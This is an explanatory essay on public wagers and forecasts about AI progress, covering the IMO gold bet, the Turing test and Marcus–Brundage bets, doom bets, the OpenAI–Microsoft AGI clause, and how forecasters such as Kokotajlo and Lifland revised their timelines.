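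The size of the win depends on the two probabilities, and Christiano measured it in bits, where one bit is a factor of two in the odds. If an AI earned gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(16/8), or 1 bit. If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(92/84), or about 0.13 bits. An onlooker who had trusted the two equally would move to 67% in favour of Yudkowsky after a gold, but only to 52% in favour of Christiano after four years without one. By his own probabilities, each man could expect to gain little. Christiano's expected gain was 0.92 × 0.13 − 0.08 × 1, or about 0.04 bits, and Yudkowsky's was about 0.05 bits.

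The bet may provide even less than one bit of evidence. Christiano first wrote that someone who gave the two men equal weight should give Yudkowsky double weight if Yudkowsky won. A commenter thought a factor of about 1.05 was more reasonable, because neither man had studied the question much. Christiano moved the advice to a footnote and agreed that it was unreasonable as a general rule. He said the bet compared a few hours of thought by each of them, while people wanted to know whose whole picture of AI was right.

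More unusually, Christiano wrote down how a gold medal would change his other forecasts:

| Forecast | Before | After a gold medal |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI by 2040 | 25% | About 40% |
| Hard takeoff (a sudden jump in AI's abilities) | 30% | About 50% |

He would also take a gold as a sign that he was too sure of his forecasts in general. Moving from 25% to 40% doubles the odds, from 1:3 to 2:3, so he was treating a gold medal as twice as likely in a world that gets transformative AI by 2040 as in one that does not. His two possible later forecasts, weighted by how likely he thought each result, have to average 25%. Because he thought a gold improbable, four years without one should have lowered his forecast only to about 24%.

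Christiano said the bet was mostly "a brute test of a particular intuition" about a field he had never worked in. His wider disagreement with Yudkowsky was about whether AI would improve smoothly, with heavy investment and visible economic effects along the way, or in jumps. The bet gave little evidence on that question, because theorem proving had attracted little investment and had no clear trend to extrapolate.

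Yudkowsky pointed out in the comments that he had first offered several predictions closer to their main disagreement. For example, he thought Christiano's view made it more likely that the world economy would double within some four-year period before the world ended, or that a company would spend $10 trillion on training one model. Christiano was willing to bet on fast economic growth, but had trouble finding terms that would let Yudkowsky collect before the end of the world. They had also looked for an event that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that he too could be badly surprised, but found nothing that would resolve in time.

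Christiano later added that the way they chose the bet's subject had worked against him. Yudkowsky had picked the statement of Christiano's that he most disagreed with, and an opponent who chooses this way will tend to find a forecaster's worst mistake. Christiano at first thought gold by 2025 was out of reach, but he raised his estimate within the week after looking at old problems and medal thresholds, before seeing any new progress in AI. He thought he had made the common mistake of overrating the difficulty of tasks in his own field.

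### What would count as gold?

Yudkowsky and Christiano had worded the bet slightly differently. Yudkowsky referred to "the technical capability existing by end of 2025", while Christiano referred to an AI built before the contest. The difference began to matter once AI companies came close to gold. In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced a score of 28 points out of 42, one point short of gold, but its system had needed days for some of the problems. Christiano had said in advance that a silver or bronze, which he thought much more likely than gold, would not change his views.

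People who had put play money on the bet then argued over the wording. The Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* would resolve as yes if either Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. One trader thought that a new model should win the bet, at least in spirit, if it could earn gold on the 2024 problems without having seen them. Another replied that a model built after the 2024 contest could not satisfy a condition about AI built before it. Christiano said there that he would now judge by the 2025 contest alone. In another Manifold comment, Yudkowsky wrote that he expected the two of them to work out how the bet had settled and write it up.

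Before the 2025 contest, Christiano explained on Manifold how he would decide the bet. An AI could answer in ordinary language or in a formal proof language, but a problem would count only if it was fully solved. He would accept a company's own marking if it looked defensible. The system had to finish each day's problems within four and a half hours. The company had to choose its software and settings beforehand, and could not report the best of a hundred full attempts. He would have given 10% rather than 8% if companies had until the end of the year to try the 2025 problems. If Yudkowsky claimed victory on such a late attempt, Christiano would not love it but would not call it crazy, because the two men would have been predicting different events.

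Almost none of this was needed. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six IMO problems, in two sessions of four and a half hours and without tools or internet access. Three former IMO medallists marked the proofs and gave them 35 points, the gold threshold. Google DeepMind then announced the same score, which the contest's own markers had confirmed. Both announcements appear in the LessWrong thread *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*. A reader there recalls that Manifold's traders put the chance at about 40% just before the news. According to a later comment under Christiano's post, the Manifold question resolved as yes "with Paul confirming".

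Yudkowsky therefore won his bit. But both men had thought a gold unlikely, so their Brier scores were poor, at 0.85 for Christiano and 0.71 for Yudkowsky. Neither model solved the sixth problem, so Christiano's 4% forecast about the hardest problem did well, though Yudkowsky had not bet against it. Christiano had also said he would change his other forecasts somewhat less if an AI won gold in only some of the years and without solving the hardest problems, which is what happened. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) went further and argued that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve.

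Christiano wrote the new probabilities down beforehand, which made it harder for him to explain the result away. But his move from 25% to 40% started from what he believed in February 2022, and by the summer of 2025 he had seen more than three years of other news. He had already said before the contest that public progress in mathematics was near the 90th percentile of what he had expected. A promise to double his odds, whatever they had become by then, would have accounted for that news better than a promise to arrive at 40%.

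### An economics exam and a raven with a key

By January 2023 Barnett was betting on the other side. The economist Bryan Caplan had given ChatGPT one of his midterm exams and marked it a D. He bet Barnett that no AI would get an A on at least five of six of his exams by the end of January 2029. Two months later GPT-4 took the same midterm and got an A. Caplan wrote that AI enthusiasts had cried wolf for decades and that GPT-4 was the wolf. That one A did not settle the bet, but traders on Manifold gave Caplan only a 7% chance of winning.

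Another bet shows what can go wrong when the side that expects fast progress is in a hurry. In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander predicted that AI image generators would soon learn to put the right objects in the right places. A reader called Vitor thought the problem was more fundamental, because the systems had no real model of the world. They bet $100 on five descriptions of odd scenes. One asked for a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's beak. Alexander would win if, by June 2025, an AI could get at least three of the five scenes right in every detail, with ten attempts at each. If the two disagreed, the pseudonymous writer Gwern would judge.

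Alexander announced after three months that he had won, using pictures from Google's Imagen. Google did not let the model draw people, so the pictures showed robots instead. Readers also disputed whether some of the details were right, and Alexander withdrew the claim. He announced his victory again in July 2025, using pictures from the GPT-4o image generator. OpenAI had released it in late March 2025, so he won with about two months of the three years left. His first announcement was an easy mistake for someone judging his own bet. Barnett, by contrast, conceded a bet that he could still have contested.

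### Who has won so far

The people who expected faster progress won all four bets in the table below, which leaves out Caplan's because it does not fall due until 2029. The four results are not independent, because Barnett and Besiroglu lost two of the bets on the same list of milestones, and that list included the olympiad gold, judged by Christiano's criteria.

Counting results before all the deadlines have passed also favours people who bet that something will happen, because they can win as soon as it happens or their opponent gives up. People who bet against it usually have to wait until the deadline. This matters most for Helm-Burger's bet, which ended more than six years early, and much less for the olympiad and image bets, which both ran into their final year.

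| How the bet ended | Number | Bets | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early concession | 2 | Seven milestones by 2026; seven milestones by 2030 | Tomás B.; Helm-Burger |
| Result under the agreed terms | 2 | Olympiad gold; image composition | Yudkowsky; Alexander |

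## Which bets are still open, and who will judge them?

Several bets remain open, including Caplan's on his economics exams, and their deadlines run from the end of 2027 to the end of 2044. Most of the bets other than Caplan's concern events closer to AGI than winning an olympiad medal, so it is harder to tell whether they have happened.

### Twenty-four hours of questions

The oldest of the open bets is between Kapor and Kurzweil. In *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), the first wager on the Long Now Foundation's website Long Bets, Kapor predicted that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor is right and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kapor is wrong.

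Alan Turing never fixed how long the questioning should last or how expert the judges should be. Kurzweil and Kapor therefore wrote their own rules, which Kurzweil (2002) published in *A wager on the Turing test*. A trial has four steps:

1. Three judges each question one computer and three people by text message, spending two hours on each. That makes 24 hours of conversation.
2. The judges must not know the three people, and none of the four candidates has to tell the truth about their life.
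3. Each judge decides whether each candidate is a human or a machine, and ranks the four from least to most human.
4. The computer passes if it fools at least two judges and its median rank is at least as high as that of two of the three people.

An official session consists of at least three trials. Kurzweil and Kapor did not specify how many the computer has to pass, and that could decide the bet. If an AI were so convincing that each judge ranked the four candidates at random and called the lowest one the machine, it would pass a single trial 56% of the time, because it is competing with three real people. In a session of three trials, it would pass at least one 92% of the time, at least two 59% of the time, and all three only 18% of the time.

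The published tests are much easier than the one in the bet. In Jones and Bergen's study of GPT-4.5, each judge chatted with one person and one AI at the same time. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, the judges were students and paid online participants, and they had five minutes, or fifteen in a replication. GPT-4.5 passed for the human 73% of the time when it was told to play a character and 36% of the time when it wasn't. The bet allows made-up life stories, so the AI could play a character there too, but it would have to keep it up for two hours with each judge.

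*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports another pass, in Finnish. In 36 games, judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. That sample is too small to rule out that judges would be right two-thirds of the time over a longer series.

Kurzweil did not claim victory in his bet with Kapor when the organisers of a 2014 contest announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he posted a transcript showing the chatbot's weaknesses and said he expected a long period of dubious claims. In *Kurzweil does not accept victory* (2014), he pointed readers to the rules he and Kapor had agreed on.

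Nobody appears to have held an official session yet. Kurzweil can call one at any time if he pays for it, and a failure would lose him only that money, since he wins if any computer passes before the end of 2029. Long Now can refuse to run more than two early sessions, so he can count on three chances, including the final one. If two passes out of three were enough, the perfectly convincing AI would have a 93% chance of succeeding in at least one of the three sessions. In late 2025, Kurzweil's chance stood at 85% on the forecasting site Metaculus, on a question written by Barnett (2020), *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*.

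### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

The open bet that comes closest to a direct test of AGI falls due much sooner, at the end of 2027. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of current AI, made it at the end of 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had just left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the ten tasks they agreed on. If AI can do at least eight by the deadline, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage will give $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses.

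| Task | Could a test decide it? | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and answer questions about it | Mostly | Probably within reach |
| Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text | Mostly | Probably within reach |
| Write engaging short biographies and obituaries with no invented facts | The facts, but not the writing | Uncertain |
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve its puzzles | Yes | Close |
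| Write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases | The cases, but not the persuasion | Probably within reach |
| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Partly | Not reliable |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction | No | No accepted example |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | No | No accepted example |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | No | Arguable |
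| Turn proofs from mathematical papers into a form that a computer can check | Yes | Close |

The evidence is best for games and proofs. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) collects results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, including those on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard set-up and 99.9% when it could keep its earlier reasoning from one move to the next. On 96% of levels, it needed fewer actions than the median human. These are small puzzle games, so a judge might still want to see Astra learn a fast-paced commercial game.

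In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. It said an internal model had produced the proof and Astra had then converted it into a checkable form. Such a conversion is probably harder than any the bet requires. But Marcus and Brundage later clarified that an AI has to convert all 20 proofs, on papers that build only on mathematics already in the formal libraries. An AI with a 97% chance of converting each proof would have only a 54% chance of converting all 20.

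The film and novel tasks no longer look difficult in principle. By 2025, Google's Gemini models could take in three hours of video at once, and a novel is a much smaller input. It is less clear whether the models are reliable on works that nobody has yet discussed online.

The bet is about what is technically feasible with roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task, which is easily enough to build a program that looks up every case. Lawyers who use chatbots are still commonly embarrassed by invented court cases, but their carelessness is poor evidence about this task. AI seems further from writing bug-free code. Astra scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of practical computer work, and METR's time horizon of about a week is for tasks on which AI fails half the time.

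Marcus's *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2 September 2026) put the number of tasks AI had solved at "approximately zero" just before OpenAI released Astra. That estimate now looks too low, at least for games and proofs.

Brundage still has a hard bet to win. He can miss two tasks and still win, but three of them (the books, the screenplays and the discoveries) have no agreed test. Even if AI did the other seven, the judges would have to accept at least one of these three. Experts often disagree about work of this kind. In 2012 the Pulitzer jury for fiction picked three finalists, and the board gave no prize.

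The discovery task may be Brundage's best chance. A supporter could argue that a solution to Navier–Stokes is at least as impressive as a lot of Nobel-winning work. An opponent could answer that a proof is not a scientific discovery, or that answering an old question does not shift a paradigm. That disagreement could easily decide the bet. One reader commented on the original post that the prize-level tasks demanded substantially more than AGI and that Marcus had got a good deal.

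Miles Brundage is risking $20,000 to win $2,000 from Gary Marcus, so he should be more than 91% sure of winning. In early January 2025, the forecast on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* was 17% for Brundage, based on 54 forecasters. Marcus needed only a 9% chance of winning, and they later added a note asking readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. Both have promised to donate their stake whoever wins, so the bet only decides who chooses the charity.

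### Betting on the end of the world

A person who expects AI to kill everyone cannot collect on an ordinary bet, so Caplan has the optimist pay first. Under the terms in Caplan (2017), he gave Yudkowsky $100 in January 2017, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless unaligned AI has ended the world before 1 January 2030. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan quotes the main condition, that the world has not ended if biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth".

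This amounts to a loan that Yudkowsky repays only if humanity survives. Let *p* be the chance that it doesn't, and *r* the yearly return, after inflation, that he could get elsewhere or would have to pay to borrow. The loan breaks even for him when

100 = (1 − p) × 200 / (1 + r)^13, or p = 1 − (1 + r)^13 / 2

| Yearly return after inflation (*r*) | Break-even chance of doom (*p*) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
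| 2% | 35% |
| 5% | 6% |
| 5.5% | about 0% |

If Yudkowsky can get a return of 5.5% or more a year on the money, he should take it even if he thinks AI is harmless. Caplan should bet if he thinks the chance of doom is below the break-even figure for his own rate of return. Suppose both men put the chance of doom at 20%, but Caplan's savings earn 2% and Yudkowsky can get 5% from the money. Both would then want to bet, even though they agree about the risk. Yudkowsky also warned that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong view.

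Greg Colbourn, who is campaigning for a pause in AI development, later took $250 from Caplan on the same terms as Yudkowsky and owes $500, adjusted for inflation, in 2030. Because he got his money later than Yudkowsky, he is in effect paying a higher interest rate, so his bet is stronger evidence of his beliefs. He also made a €10,000 bet with a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, who described it in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€*. Colbourn thought AGI was zero to five years away and had about a 90% chance of bringing doom. His opponent put the yearly risk of extinction at one in ten million. The opponent sent the €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group, so that it would be used against the danger Colbourn feared.

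Trust is a bigger problem for large sums. Colbourn offered to bet as much as $250,000, but had difficulty guaranteeing repayment. A pessimist who sets aside the repayment as security ties up twice what the optimist paid, which removes most of the benefit of being paid early. Borrowing doesn't help much either. In the discussion of the €10,000 bet, one participant could get only loans secured on cryptocurrency, at about 10% interest.

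These bets hardly need a judge, because the optimists win if they are alive to collect. The pessimists can never be publicly proved right, and they would lose even if AI took over the world but left some people alive, which many of them would consider a catastrophe.

### Growth as a substitute for AGI

Bettors can avoid the word AGI by betting on its economic effects. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records an August 2026 wager on whether American output per person, after inflation, will grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. The United States last grew that fast when it was arming for the Second World War. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others risk $60,000 to win $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho, so they break even at a probability of 20%. Both sides measure growth from the previous peak, so a recovery from a slump does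 not count.

The losers will find it hard to dispute an official statistic, but AI could make more and more of the goods that such statistics measure badly. Caplan and Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, tried to deal with this in a bet that runs to 2044. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan writes that Karnofsky suspects AI will change the world economy dramatically, for better or worse. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if it is plausible that at least one year met their conditions, with world output measured "conceptually, as opposed to officially". Caplan decides what is plausible. He has a perfect betting record to protect, so he might find it hard to be generous, though an absurd ruling would hurt his reputation.

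Financial markets also offer an indirect and continuous test. If people expected explosive growth soon, they would have less reason to save, and interest rates after inflation should rise. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports that economists look for signs of the boom in these rates, and that the market did not react to Huang's announcement. Even a large rise in rates would be ambiguous, since government borrowing can also raise them.

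### Offers without takers

Elon Musk, unlike Brundage, did not reply when Marcus offered him a bet. In 2022 Musk suggested that AGI would probably arrive by 2029, and Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 that it would not. The entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa matched the money and other experts raised the pool to $500,000, as Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) recount in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*. Musk would have won if AI passed at least three of five tests: understanding films, understanding novels, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and converting mathematical proofs. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, offered to host the bet alongside Kurzweil's.

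Marcus has since offered Musk a $1 million bet twice, and Musk answered neither offer. The first followed Musk's 2024 prediction about the end of 2025. The second came in 2026, after Musk said that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027.

Wadhwa and Marcus argued in 2022 that if Musk would not bet, he should admit that his forecasts were off-the-cuff hunches. But Musk was then worth more than $200 billion, so the winnings could not have mattered to him, and accepting would have given a critic years of publicity. He may also have thought that a robot cook had little to do with what he meant by AGI. His silence is some evidence that he would not defend his date in detail, but very little evidence about whether the date was right.

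Musk's silence did not show that Marcus was right. If Musk had accepted the bet, he would now be the strong favourite. Four of its five tests reappeared on the list Marcus agreed with Brundage, and at least three of those four now look close or within reach. By January 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance that AI would pass more than two of the five before 2030, which is what Musk would have needed to win.

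An unanswered offer to bet is better evidence about the person who made it if somebody might have accepted. Marcus and his allies put their names to specific tests, a threshold and a sum that Wadhwa and Marcus called real money to them. But they addressed the offer to one very busy man who seemed unlikely to answer, so they risked much less than they would have in a bet. Barnett and Besiroglu took a greater risk by inviting anyone to bet against them, and they lost money as a result.

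### Who could rule that AGI has arrived?

The bets and contracts rely on very different judges, and none of them has general authority to declare that AGI exists.

| Judge | Who chooses the members | What they rule on | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing test committee | Kurzweil and Kapor choose one each and agree on a third | How to run the test, and who the judges are | No session yet, as far as is known |
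| Marcus–Brundage panel | Both bettors | Whether AI can do eight of the ten tasks | The published terms name nobody |
| Manifold moderators | Manifold | Unclear questions on the site | Active |
| OpenAI–Microsoft expert panel | Not stated when OpenAI announced it | Whether OpenAI is right to declare AGI | Apparently abolished |

The great advantage of a panel chosen by both sides is that each bettor has accepted the judges in advance. Marcus and Brundage gave theirs broad discretion, permission to consult anyone and perhaps months to decide. The panel may also count a task that no existing system has attempted, if one could have done it at the agreed cost. This stops Brundage from losing merely because no company tried to have an AI write a screenplay, but it makes the judges rule on something nobody has seen. It would be easier to choose the judges now than at the end of 2027, when each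 man will know which judges would favour him.

If Kurzweil and Kapor cannot agree on a third committee member, Long Now appoints one, so the bet depends on Long Now staying interested for 27 years. *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* recommends closing the Long Bets site, partly because its pages were effectively unusable for several years.

Forecasting sites settle far more questions than any panel, but they often leave the hard judgments to someone else. Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* resolves only when Long Now announces the winner. In Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*, moderators may decide an ambiguous case by consensus or cancel the question. Cancelling is fair to traders, who get their play money back, but it doesn't settle the disagreement.

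The panel with by far the most money at stake came from a business contract. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and its early deals with Microsoft limited Microsoft's rights once AGI arrived. Willison (2026) traces that limit's history in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. A 2023 agreement reportedly replaced the charter's definition with a financial one: systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits for early investors. An accountant could probably check that, but a company could earn the money with AI far below human ability, or fail to earn it even with AI that surpasses humans.

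*The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, October 2025) said that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would also end then, or in 2030 if that came first. This gave OpenAI a strong reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a strong reason to deny it, so an outside judge made sense.

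The arrangement lasted six months. On 27 April 2026, OpenAI announced in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2026) that the revenue payments would run through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. Microsoft's licence now runs through 2032 and is no longer exclusive. The announcement does not mention the panel, and Willison concludes that the AGI clause is dead. With billions of dollars at stake, both companies apparently preferred fixed dates to a ruling on whether AGI had arrived.

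That September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, whose company sells AI chips, also declared that AGI had arrived. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* counted this as his second such declaration that year. Neither man defined AGI or gave a test for it. Brockman's remark would not have gone to the panel even under the old agreement, because he was speaking for himself and only a declaration by OpenAI counted.

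## How have individual forecasters changed their dates?

Most people who change their minds about AI timelines do so without a bet, a judge or an announcement. A few have published an old date, a new date and sometimes a reason, and the table lists 23 revisions by six of them. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates up to January 2026 come from a history that the AI Futures Project compiled that month. Some of the early dates are reconstructions. For example, Lifland inferred Kokotajlo's 2018 median of 2070 from a Metaculus answer in which Kokotajlo gave human-level AI a 30% chance by 2040.

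| Forecaster | When | Milestone | Old median | New median | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Early 2020 | AGI | 2070 | 2050 | None recorded |
| Kokotajlo | Nov 2020 | AGI, then a "point of no return" | 2050 | 2030 | His own settings in Cotra's model |
| Kokotajlo | Aug 2021 | AGI | 2030 | 2029 | None recorded |
| Kokotajlo | Dec 2022 | AGI | 2029 | 2027 | None recorded, but he had joined OpenAI that year |
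| Kokotajlo | Feb 2025 | AGI | 2027 | 2028 | An argument about the gap between benchmarks and real work |
| Kokotajlo | Aug 2025 | AGI | 2028 | End of 2029 | A conversation with Greenblatt |
| Kokotajlo | Jan 2026 | AGI | End of 2029 | Dec 2030 | Progress slower than in AI 2027; a new model |
| Kokotajlo | Apr 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | Faster growth in time horizons; Claude Opus 4.6 |
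| Kokotajlo | Aug 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Nov 2027 | Two new methods that agreed with the old one |
| Lifland | July 2022 | AGI | 2060 | 2050 | Surprising scores on MATH and MMLU |
| Lifland | Jan 2024 | AGI | 2050 | 2038 | Forgotten; probably GPT-4 and similar progress |
| Lifland | Mid-2024 | AGI | 2038 | 2035 | Forgotten; partly the company he kept |
| Lifland | Dec 2024 | AGI | 2035 | 2032 | Early versions of the AI 2027 model; a research benchmark |
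| Lifland | Apr 2025 | AGI | 2032 | 2031 | The finished AI 2027 model |
| Lifland | July 2025 | AGI | 2031 | 2033 | Corrections to that model; evidence that AI slowed programmers down |
| Lifland | Nov 2025 | AGI | 2033 | 2035 | Early results from the next model |
| Lifland | Apr 2026 | Automated Coder | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| Lifland | Aug 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2030 | Jan 2030 | The two new methods |
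| Cotra | Aug 2022 | Transformative AI | 2050 | 2040 | A lower bar for "transformative", and others |
| Cotra | Feb 2026 | 99% of remote jobs, then Top-Expert-Dominating AI | About 2036 | Early 2030s | Not presented as a revision |
| Barnett | Dec 2022 | World output grows over 30% in a year | Later, but not stated | 2047 | Language models reasoned better than he had thought |
| Hinton | Spring 2023 | General-purpose AI | 30–50 years away | 5–20 years away | Digital systems may learn better than brains |
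| Erdil | Apr 2025 | 99% of remote jobs, then all remote work | About 2063 | About 2045 | Not presented as a revision |

### Kokotajlo and Lifland

Kokotajlo made the largest changes to his forecast before he was well known. He later recalled that in 2020 he went through the spreadsheet behind Cotra's forecast, changed each setting he thought was wrong, and got a median of about 2030, compared with Cotra's 2050 or so. He said that working with the model had changed his intuitions, and that he had not started from a date and chosen settings to match.

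Since then his estimates have stayed within a narrow range. In January 2026 his median was December 2030, almost the same as the median he gave in November 2020, although the earlier one was for a "point of no return". Between those two forecasts, he moved his estimate to as early as 2027 and then back to later dates.

Lifland started with a much later date and moved it much further over the same period. In 2021 he roughly shared Karnofsky's median of 2060, partly because he assumed that people who go into AI safety are selected for expecting AI soon. The MATH results that made Barnett doubt his bets in 2022 led Lifland to move his date ten years earlier. He moved it another fifteen years earlier in two steps during 2024, but no longer remembers exactly why. He guesses that GPT-4 and further thought about Cotra's 2022 revision contributed to the first step. For the second, he mentions having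 spent a lot of time around people with shorter timelines.

The admission is unusually frank. It also means that more than half of the total change in his forecast between 2021 and 2025 has no explanation from the time, even though he forecasts for a living and keeps better records than most.

### The date in the title of AI 2027

AI 2027 is a month-by-month story about OpenBrain, a fictional American company that automates its programming and then its research during 2027. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Scott Alexander and others began the first draft in January 2024, when Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027. By the time they published it in April 2025, his median was 2028. Alexander acknowledged the discrepancy in the subtitle of Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

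In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that when writing the story, the group tried to choose what they thought most likely on the big questions, such as the date and whether the AIs would be misaligned. They then had to fill in details they knew were improbable. He put the chance of the particular goals they gave their AIs at perhaps 10% or 20%. A story written this way will almost certainly be wrong somewhere, and its writers can think the whole story unlikely while believing that each major choice was the best available guess.

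Newspapers treated the title as a firm forecast. In January 2026 the Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The AI Futures Project objected to the confusion of mode and median, and to two other problems in the coverage. Three of the reports implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. Four attributed the dates on the group's website to Kokotajlo, but by default the site showed the model's output with Lifland's settings, which gave later dates. Readers could therefore have compared Kokotajlo's most likely year with the model's output under Lifland's settings and mistaken the difference for a change of mind.

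The website did show whose settings it was using, but the group accepted some of the blame because it had not prominently displayed its old medians or its new mode. It switched the default to Kokotajlo's settings and added a paragraph about uncertainty to the scenario's foreword.

In 2022, Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. Stein-Perlman (2022) posted the news on the Effective Altruism Forum under the title *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*. A commenter asked him to add the word "median" to the title, and perhaps the 15% chance she gave to transformative AI by 2030, so that nobody would conclude they were safe until 2040.

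The headlines about a delay did not stay accurate for long either. By August 2026 Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was November 2027.

### What changed inside the model

The lengthening during 2025 owed more to modelling than to news about AI. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the model behind AI 2027 and compared the two, using Lifland's settings and a milestone called the superhuman coder, which is somewhat more demanding than the Automated Coder. The old model gave January 2027 and the new one gave December 2031. The group broke down the five-year difference:

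| What changed | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up AI research less before it can do all the programming | 2 years |
| New estimates for various settings, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower projected growth in the leading company's computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Computing power for experiments counted as a separate input | 1 year |

Only about 0.6 years of this change clearly came from measured AI performance, because 80% time horizons had grown more slowly than the old settings implied. The largest item was mostly a correction to the old model, which had assumed, without its builders noticing, that software improvements do not get harder to find. The old model also had a bug that exaggerated how much AI would help with research in the years before full automation. An outside critic had already prompted some corrections that summer.

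Lifland's own forecast needed less correction than his model's. In April 2025, the model's median date for the superhuman coder was December 2028, but he forecast 2030 because he expected the model to contain mistakes he hadn't found. He made the same kind of adjustment to the new model's date, but a smaller one.

Kokotajlo instead deferred to the model. He wrote in December 2025 that it conflicted with his intuition that the Automated Coder could not be more than five years away, and that his intuition was probably wrong. He said he would shorten his timeline if time horizons kept growing at their recent pace or if AI revenue at least quadrupled in 2026, and lengthen it if revenue only doubled. He thought it more likely than not that the growth of time horizons would slow within a year or two.

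Growth didn't slow in the next three months, and in April the AI Futures Project moved both men's dates for the Automated Coder and Top-Expert-Dominating AI about a year and a half earlier. It did so because METR had revised its task suite, several new models had kept to the fast trend of the previous two years, and both forecasters now thought horizons were doubling more quickly. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5.

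Kokotajlo changed a fourth input on his own. He had thought an Automated Coder would need an 80% time horizon of three years, but after seeing Claude Opus 4.6 he reduced that to one year. This removes log₂(3), or about 1.6, doublings. At four months each, that is roughly six months, or a third of his total change. The true share is probably lower, because doublings can speed up in the real model. This part of the revision came from his impression of how good one AI was, so someone less impressed by it could have accepted all of METR's data and changed their forecast less.

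A reader then asked what would move the forecasts next. The AI Futures Project suggested horizons that were clearly growing faster than exponentially, a reliable series of measurements of how much AI speeds up programmers, and revenue from AI coding. By August the group had built the last two into its model. Lifland and colleagues gave the most weight to the speed-up, which they call uplift. If AI makes programmers *U* times as fast, the simple version assumes that *U* − 1 doubles at regular intervals of *D* months until it reaches the level of an Automated Coder:

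months remaining = D × log₂[(U at Automated Coder − 1) / (U today − 1)]

Kokotajlo estimated a speed-up of 2 today and 20 at the milestone, with a doubling time of 5 months. That gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which puts the milestone in May 2028. The full model gives an earlier date because it also lets AI accelerate its own development.

Today's speed-up is the weak point in this calculation. A METR study had found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. A survey of Anthropic's own staff had found about 4, which is probably too high. With Kokotajlo's other two numbers unchanged, a speed-up of 1.2 gives May 2029 and one of 4 gives September 2027. That 20-month difference is larger than the change either forecaster made that August.

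Kokotajlo was struck that forecasts based on horizons, uplift and revenue gave him nearly the same date, and he became slightly more confident. He had guessed the inputs without calculating what dates they would produce. But Lifland and colleagues conceded that they might have subconsciously favoured settings that confirmed their existing views, so the agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent forecasts would be.

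The August dates are also defined slightly differently, because the group decided that its forecasts would from then on assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. Its documentation had implied that the earlier forecasts allowed for a slowdown, but some of the forecasters had been assuming there would be none. This clarification may account for some of August's small shift.

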